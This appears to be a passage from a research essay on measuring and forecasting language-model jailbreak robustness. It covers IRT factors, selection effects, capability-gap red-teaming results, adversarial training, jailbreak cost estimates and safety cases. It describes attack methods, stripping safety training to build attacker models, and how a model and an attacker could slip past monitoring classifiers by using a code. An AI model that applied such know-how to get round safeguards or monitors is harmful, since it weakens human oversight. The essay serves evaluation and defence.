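Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with up to 192 models and eight benchmarks. They estimated a separate θ for each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete data to look for a smaller number of factors that could explain the correlations among the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

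They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three tests of refusing harmful requests are at one end of the first factor, and a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful is at the other. A model can therefore raise its average on the harmful requests by refusing indiscriminately, but it would score worse on the harmless ones.

The study did not control for capability. It has no measure of general ability, so it can't show whether any of the three factors is partly ability under another name. Truthfulness is the obvious suspect, since TruthfulQA is one of the two benchmarks that define it and tracked capability closely in the work of Ren and colleagues. (The two studies scored TruthfulQA in different ways, so the link may be weaker here.)

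The third factor might reflect the scoring method as much as a kind of harm, because the two benchmarks that define it are the only two in the set scored by matching phrases in the response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern and say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three from the data. The finding that one trait is not enough is much firmer, since a separate analysis of the individual prompts also rejected a single trait.

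Another approach adds terms for known causes of difficulty. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and used this formula:

P(safe) = σ(*a*[(θ + δ) − (*b* + γ + τ)])

The new terms are δ for how a particular model's safety changes in a language, γ for the language's overall difficulty, and τ for any extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. Forty *anchor* prompts, chosen because they behaved much the same in every language, keep the scale comparable.

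None of the formula's new terms represents failure to understand. If a model can't read a language, its confused but harmless responses make prompts in that language look easy to handle safely. The formula alone could not rule this out as the reason 22 of the configurations, including all those of the Grok family, were most vulnerable in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore had a language model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses. It found them in 2.2% of the responses, and correcting for them changed the success rate by less than 1%. Grok was still 6 to 9 percentage points more vulnerable in English than in the languages with little training data, so incomprehension can't explain that gap.

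### Different models, different prompts

If incapacity distorts the score, an obvious fix is to score each model only on the attacks it understood. This creates a new problem, because the models then face different attacks. Suppose a test has 500 harmful requests in plain language and 500 in a difficult code, and only the larger of two models can read the code:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
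| Plain requests refused | 400 of 500 (80%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Coded requests understood | 0 | 500 |
| Coded requests refused | none | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Refused, out of all understood | 400 of 500 (80%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

The large model refuses more of the plain requests, the only ones both models understood, but the small model appears more robust because it scores 80% against the large model's 70%. The large model's average is lower because it also includes the coded requests, which are harder to refuse. This is a *selection problem*, since a model's ability determines which prompts count toward its score.

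The simplest remedy is to compare models only on the attacks that all of them understood. In the example, this gives 80% for the small model and 90% for the large one, which is a fair comparison of how they treat plain requests. But it excludes the coded requests, where the large model is most vulnerable. Adding one very weak model to the comparison can also leave almost no attacks, because only those it understood are kept.

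Comparing models on the same attacks can mislead if some models can't follow them, and the results also depend on which attacks are chosen. After the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models (slightly fewer for models that can't process images). Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest to attack in the contest by a wide margin. On the shared set, 45% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%.

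The shared set contains up to nine attacks for each pair of model and scenario, so it includes more attacks from models that were easy to break. Those attacks transferred poorly to robust models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 taken from Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A set with more attacks from robust models would produce different scores. The shared set also favours new models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16%, far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but part of the improvement may be because nobody in the contest had developed attacks against it.

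**Attacks matched to ability.** A tester can instead use harmless text to find the hardest code each model reads reliably, then write that model's test requests in that code. Both models then understand nearly every request, so neither is counted as robust because it was confused. In the example, the small model would get plain requests and refuse 80% of them, while the large model would get coded requests and refuse 50%.

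Those figures help estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, since that attacker would also adapt the attack to the target, as the contestants did. They are less useful for comparing the models' caution, because the large model's lower rate could come from the code being unfamiliar to its safety training, a difficulty absent from the small model's test.

**Modelling both traits.** The third remedy keeps all the prompts and estimates capability and caution together. One formula uses a model's capability and the difficulty of decoding a prompt to calculate the chance that the model understands it. A second uses the model's caution θ and the prompt's difficulty *b* to calculate the chance that the model refuses a prompt it has understood. Harmless prompts in the same codes provide the data for the first formula, and refusals of understood prompts provide the data for the second.

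Such a model can estimate how often the small model would refuse if it could read every request. The large model refuses 90% of plain requests and the small model refuses 80%. With *a* = 1, the large model's θ is therefore about 0.81 higher, because ln(0.9 / 0.1) is 2.20 and ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.39. The large model refuses half of the coded requests, so their *b* equals its θ. The small model's θ is 0.81 lower, so the formula predicts that it would refuse 31% of them. It would then refuse about 55% of all 1,000 requests, compared with 70% for the large model.

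Some work supports estimating the two together. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) extend IRT to *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. In their formula, a model is most likely to succeed when its tendency falls within a band that suits the task, so too much caution can cause failure as well as too little. To measure these tendencies, they wrote easy questions on which lack of skill would rarely matter. Predictions that used both capability and propensity were better than those that used either alone. Their tests covered tendencies such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, but not refusing jailbreaks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how to use system prompts to move the same model along a propensity scale from −3 to +3, which could help testers vary caution while changing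 ability as little as possible.

The weakness of the joint approach is that the 31% in the example is pure extrapolation, because the small model never understood a coded request. The prediction assumes that the code makes refusal harder for both models to the same degree. If the small model would refuse coded requests it understood as often as plain ones, its average would be 80% and it would be the more robust of the two. A tester could check this by training the small model to read the code, using only harmless text, and then counting how often it refuses harmful requests in that code. The training might change how readily the model refuses, so the tester should also repeat the plain requests.

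## Forecasting robustness as models grow more capable

Developers who want to predict how well their next model will withstand attacks often have only the attack success rates of earlier models to extrapolate from. These rates are a poor basis for a forecast because they combine factors that can change at different speeds. They rise as models get better at understanding the prompts and carrying out the requested tasks, and fall as models refuse more often.

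### Three generations with the same refusal rate

Take three successive models from one developer. Understanding (*u*) and skill (*c*) improve each time. The table shows useful success if the refusal rate *r* stays at 50%, the refusal rate that would hold success at 4%, and a case in which refusals improve faster than that:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the attack (*u*) | 20% | 60% | 95% |
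| Does the task well (*c*) | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Useful success if *r* stays at 50% | 4% | 21% | 43% |
| *r* needed to hold success at 4% | 50% | about 90% | about 95% |
| *r* if safety training improves quickly | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| Useful success in that case | 4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

With *r* fixed, success rises more than tenfold although the safety training has not changed. Nobody could have predicted this from the first model's 4%. A second score helps only a little. A straight line through 4% and 21% gives 38% for the third model, which is close. But it gives 55% for a fourth, which is impossible because success cannot exceed 50% when *r* is 50%. Assuming instead that success grows by the same factor each time gives 110% for the third model.

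The score's upper limit, 1 − *r*, is a better guide than the trend. The first model scores 4% but could reach 50% if only its understanding and skill improved. A model with the third model's abilities and a refusal rate of 95.3% also scores 4% but could reach only 4.7%. A forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which one could rise much further.

In the last two rows, success falls because willingness falls by a larger factor than ability rises. Between the first and second models, *uc* rises from 8% to 42%, a factor of 5.25, while willingness drops from 50% to 8%, a factor of 6.25. So the forecast depends on whether refusals improve as a by-product of capability or only when a developer works on them.

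### The gap between attacker and target

Some evidence suggests that capability itself helps the defender, at least against an attacker who doesn't improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these wouldn't refuse to act as attackers. The four attacks imitate human methods by rephrasing the request, using persuasion, or leading up to the request over several turns. Each pairing used 50 HarmBench requests with up to about 25 tries per request, and only the most successful attack counted.

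As a measure of capability they used the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU question set. If the attacker scores *A* and the target *T*, the *capability gap* is:

gap = ln(*A* / (1 − *A*)) − ln(*T* / (1 − *T*))

The gap is zero when the two are equally capable and negative when the target is ahead. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the log odds of success:

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = *k* × gap + *b*

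The result is an S-shaped curve for the success rate itself. For their forecast they took the median line across targets, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. At a gap of zero this gives a success rate of 31%, and each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. The table applies the formula to an attacker with a score of 62% (the best attacker in the study), an attacker that always matches the target, and a person, whom Panfilov and colleagues assume would score 89.8%:

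| Target's score | Attacker at 62% | Attacker equal to target | Person at 89.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 31% | 95% |
| 70% | 20% | 31% | 82% |
| 85% | 5% | 31% | 49% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 31% | 11% |

A tester who kept using the same attacker would report a steep improvement in robustness from one model to the next, while one who upgraded the attacker each time would report none. The formula also implies that a model can become easier to break after its release. If the best available attacker improves from 62% to 80%, the attack success rate against an unchanged target at 70% rises from 20% to 54%.

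The curve held up in two checks. When it was fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family, its predictions were close to the actual success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. On a different set of harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, but success rose with the gap in the same way.

It is less clear whether capability itself protects the stronger targets. Newer models are usually both more capable and more carefully trained to refuse, and MMLU-Pro scores can't separate the two effects. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually intensive safety training and exclude those models from the forecast. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The curve may therefore reflect how much developers have recently invested in training models to refuse at each level of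 capability, and it would shift if that investment changed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, favours the second explanation. Using attacks from the first Gray Swan contest, it found that model capability accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness, and it attributes strong safeguards mainly to developers' effort. The contest data don't directly contradict the effect of the gap, because they don't measure each attacker's capability. But they make it risky to assume that refusals will improve by themselves.

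The falling success rates in the table are also compatible with the rising ones in the three-generation example. Persuasion and rephrasing use ordinary language, so *u* should be high for all but the weakest targets. HarmBench's judge also counts a weak target's incorrect answer as a success if it appears to be an attempt. Under these conditions, the success rate mostly reflects the target's willingness to comply. But if an attack needs decoding and is scored by how useful the answer is, its success rate can rise over the same series of models.

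### When the attack fails because the attacker is weak

So far we have discussed the target's incapacity, but the attacker's also affects the results of the capability-gap experiments. Each attacking model had to write its prompts in a set format, and some attempts were empty because the model failed to follow it. Panfilov and colleagues counted these as failed jailbreaks, which is reasonable for rating attackers but makes the target look more robust than it is.

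Suppose each well-formed attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. With 25 such attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on 72% of requests. If 15 of the 25 are malformed, the rate drops to 40%, even though the target is no more robust. A tester can remove this part of the problem by reporting the share of malformed attempts. Well-formed but clumsy prompts are harder to deal with, because nobody knows what a better attacker would have written until such an attacker is tested.

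This matters a good deal for the forecast about people, whose assumed score of 89.8% is far above that of any attacker in the study. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure skill at manipulation. Attack success did correlate most strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, but a correlation among language models may not hold for people. The forecast is best read as a prediction about attackers who don't learn or adapt, because human attackers learn as they go and can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, which the four attacks mostly don't do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that special training could turn a weak model into a stronger attacker than its score suggests.

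### Model size, adversarial training and computing power

The most direct evidence on size comes from FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The latest version, from ICML 2025, covers six classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and one test of refusals with StrongREJECT prompts. The attacks add text to the input and, in the stronger versions, optimise it against the model.

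To avoid mistaking incapacity for a lack of robustness, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the item correctly before the attack and got it wrong afterwards. This works well on easy tasks. The smallest Pythia model classified spam correctly 98% of the time, so nearly all its later errors came from the attack. On a harder task, choosing the less harmful of two replies, it was right only 59.4% of the time. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which even a weak attack can overturn. Small models may therefore look less robust on hard tasks than they are.

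Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

On the StrongREJECT prompts, where the Qwen models had been through safety training, larger models were consistently more robust. This finding is more convincing because the counting method favors smaller models. An attack could succeed only on a prompt that the model had refused beforehand. The smallest model refused just 56% of the prompts, compared with 98% for the largest, so its score probably reflects the requests it was most likely to refuse.

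*Adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the successful attacks, helped models of every size. On several tasks it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computing power, because they use more of it to process each example.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute. But the attacker needed more compute against larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

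That forecast is about a spam classifier under one kind of attack and doesn't cover how fast developers will spend. Another result seems more relevant to attacks that developers don't anticipate. After training against strings placed at the end of the input, larger models also resisted a similar attack that placed the strings slightly earlier, while small models learned this more slowly or hardly at all. No model reliably resisted a very different attack that placed the strings at the beginning.

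### How much work a jailbreak takes

When a determined attacker can eventually break every model, success rates no longer distinguish between models, and the effort required becomes more informative. The UK AI Security Institute has found *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. It recorded how long an expert took to find one for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness for the first model. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

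The fortyfold increase in six months comes from only two models, too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, put the time to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Times for the latest models also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Developers have been improving particular defences on particular systems, so an average across all of them would be a poor forecast for any one of them.

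FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, and estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a combination that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every area tested, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. The toolkit found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. All four were leading models in July 2026, so the more than hundredfold difference in cost is further evidence that capability alone doesn't determine robustness. The estimates depend on the toolkit, however, and FAR.AI expects a skilled attacker to find many more attacks that work.

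Both measurements cover whole systems, including any classifiers that block harmful exchanges, which makes it harder to forecast the robustness of the model itself. The institute credits the recent progress to a combination of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the fortyfold increase doesn't show how much the model's own refusals improved.

If classifiers block a share *m* of the useful harmful answers that the model would otherwise give, the formula becomes:

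useful success = *u* × (1 − *r*) × *c* × (1 − *m*)

For the third model in the example, with *r* still at 50%, a classifier that blocks 90% of those answers reduces success from 43% to 4.3%. The system then scores about as well as the first model did, although the third model's own refusals are no better. If the classifier stops working, success returns to 43%. This can happen when someone obtains the model's weights and runs it without the classifier. It can also happen as the model improves, because an attacker and a capable model may communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. In that case, *u* rises while *m* falls.

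Longer series of effort measurements would help, but outsiders may struggle to collect them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the institute might not get access to new models from either company.

### Safety cases that rest on inability

The difference between refusing and being unable also matters for the arguments developers use to justify a release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds, three of which correspond closely to the factors in the formula:

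- **Inability.** The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This requires a low *uc* on the dangerous tasks.
- **Control.** The system can't cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring. This relies on *m*.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended, even under jailbreaks. This relies on *r*.

The fourth, *deference*, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference as systems become more powerful.

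In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define an inability argument as one that holds "even absent any safeguards". They call it the simplest and best understood argument, and say that developers at the time largely relied on it. In their worked example on cyber attacks, the developer picks the easiest ways the system could cause serious harm, such as helping a non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for these and shows that the system can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the system can't manage the easiest routes to harm, it shouldn't be able to manage the harder ones.

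A low attack success rate can't show that a model lacks a capability, because the model may have been refusing. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to train the model on the test tasks and show that it still fails. This training serves the same purpose as using unaligned models in the control experiments.

Some safety-case guidance confuses robustness with incapacity. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists training that enforces refusal under the same heading as its example of a system that is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal training can't support a claim of incapacity. Dombrowski and colleagues undid it with 51 examples, and the model could still do what it had been trained to refuse.

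In the three-generation example, *uc* is 8%, 42% and 85.5%. A developer who considers anything under 10% negligible could make an inability argument for the first model but not for the other two, even if refusals improve quickly enough that useful success falls from 4% to 1.7%. For the later models, the developer has to show that refusals will hold against attackers with a strong incentive to break them.

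Real systems have moved in this direction. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about 50% two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks. In biology and chemistry, every leading model it now tests is better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors. Anthropic had also changed its novel-weapons threshold, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" such people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Its models don't meet the new threshold. After a change like that, a developer may still be able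 to argue that its models are incapable, but only in the narrower sense that they can't replace scarce expertise.

The argument can also stop holding even when the model stays the same. The institute raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the software and tools around it. Goemans and colleagues therefore include a plan for monitoring new threats and revising the safety case, and they list *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might fail. A useful defeater for an inability claim would be a score on the test tasks that triggers a new assessment well before the model reaches the dangerous level.

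### Whether to count on the jailbreak tax

A weaker kind of inability argument is that the model is dangerous but becomes much less competent under a jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* recommends that safety cases for leading models not rely on this argument, because the loss of competence was much smaller for the strongest Claude models.

Two further results support the recommendation. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak, so an attacker gained more by switching to the newer model than they lost from the jailbreak. Making the strongest automated attack better at evading the classifiers also did not make the model's answers worse, so a defender can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to use jailbreaks that degrade the answers more.

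The best reply is that the losses persist on harder tasks. They were larger on benchmarks that need more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in the preliminary agent trial, which is closer to serious misuse than a multiple-choice test. If the 40% figure holds up, a loss that large is a real obstacle for an attacker today.

The performance loss caused by a jailbreak is a much weaker basis for forecasting future risk than for estimating present risk. Suppose the loss stays at 40%, but a later agent completes 90% of such tasks without a jailbreak, up from 58.6% today. It would complete 54% of them under a jailbreak, nearly as many as today's agent completes without one. The loss would have delayed the attacker by about one improvement of that size. An attacker can also choose the least damaging jailbreak that works, and the smallest loss in the agent trial was only 1.7%. A developer could reasonably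 include a measured loss in an estimate of present risk for a specific task and attack. Treating it as a safety margin for the next model would require evidence that the loss on long tasks doesn't shrink as capability grows, and so far nobody has tested a series of models on such tasks.

### Making a forecast testable

To make a forecast that the next model can prove wrong, a developer has to predict the factors separately and write the predictions down before testing. Here is what that might look like for the third model in the example, if its developer expected refusals to stay near 50% and they in fact improved:

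| Measurement under the attack | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests understood (*u*) | 90–97% | 95% |
| Done well when understood (*c*) | 85–93% | 90% |
| Harmful requests refused when understood (*r*) | 45–55% | 77% |
| Useful success | 34–50% | 20% |

The forecast of useful success was wrong. The other rows show that the developer was right about capability but underestimated the safety training. A forecast of success alone can also come true for the wrong reasons. If understanding had stalled at 60% and refusals had dropped to 25%, useful success would have been about 41%, well within the forecast range, even though the predictions for understanding and refusals would both have been badly wrong.

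The developer should use matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests, as in the control experiments, and run them on every release, including older models that are still available. Testing an internal version of each model without safety training would directly measure how much harm the model could do if refusals failed, and an inability argument depends on that same measurement. The developer should also test each model with and without its classifiers, since *r* and *m* can fail for different reasons.

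The developer should test each generation with two attackers. One should stay the same across generations, so that changes in its success reflect the target. The other should be the strongest available at the time, because real attackers will upgrade too. For both, the developer should record malformed attempts and the time or money spent. Some attacks should be new for each generation and kept out of training. If the judge changes, the new judge should rescore the old responses.

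Measuring high refusal rates precisely also requires large samples. When *uc* is 85.5%, a refusal rate of 93% means useful success of 6%, and a refusal rate of 97% means 2.6%. With 100 understood requests, a measured refusal rate of 95% has a margin of error of about four points, which is too wide to tell these cases apart. With 1,000, the margin is about 1.4 points, which is narrow enough to show whether refusals are keeping up with the model's growing capability.
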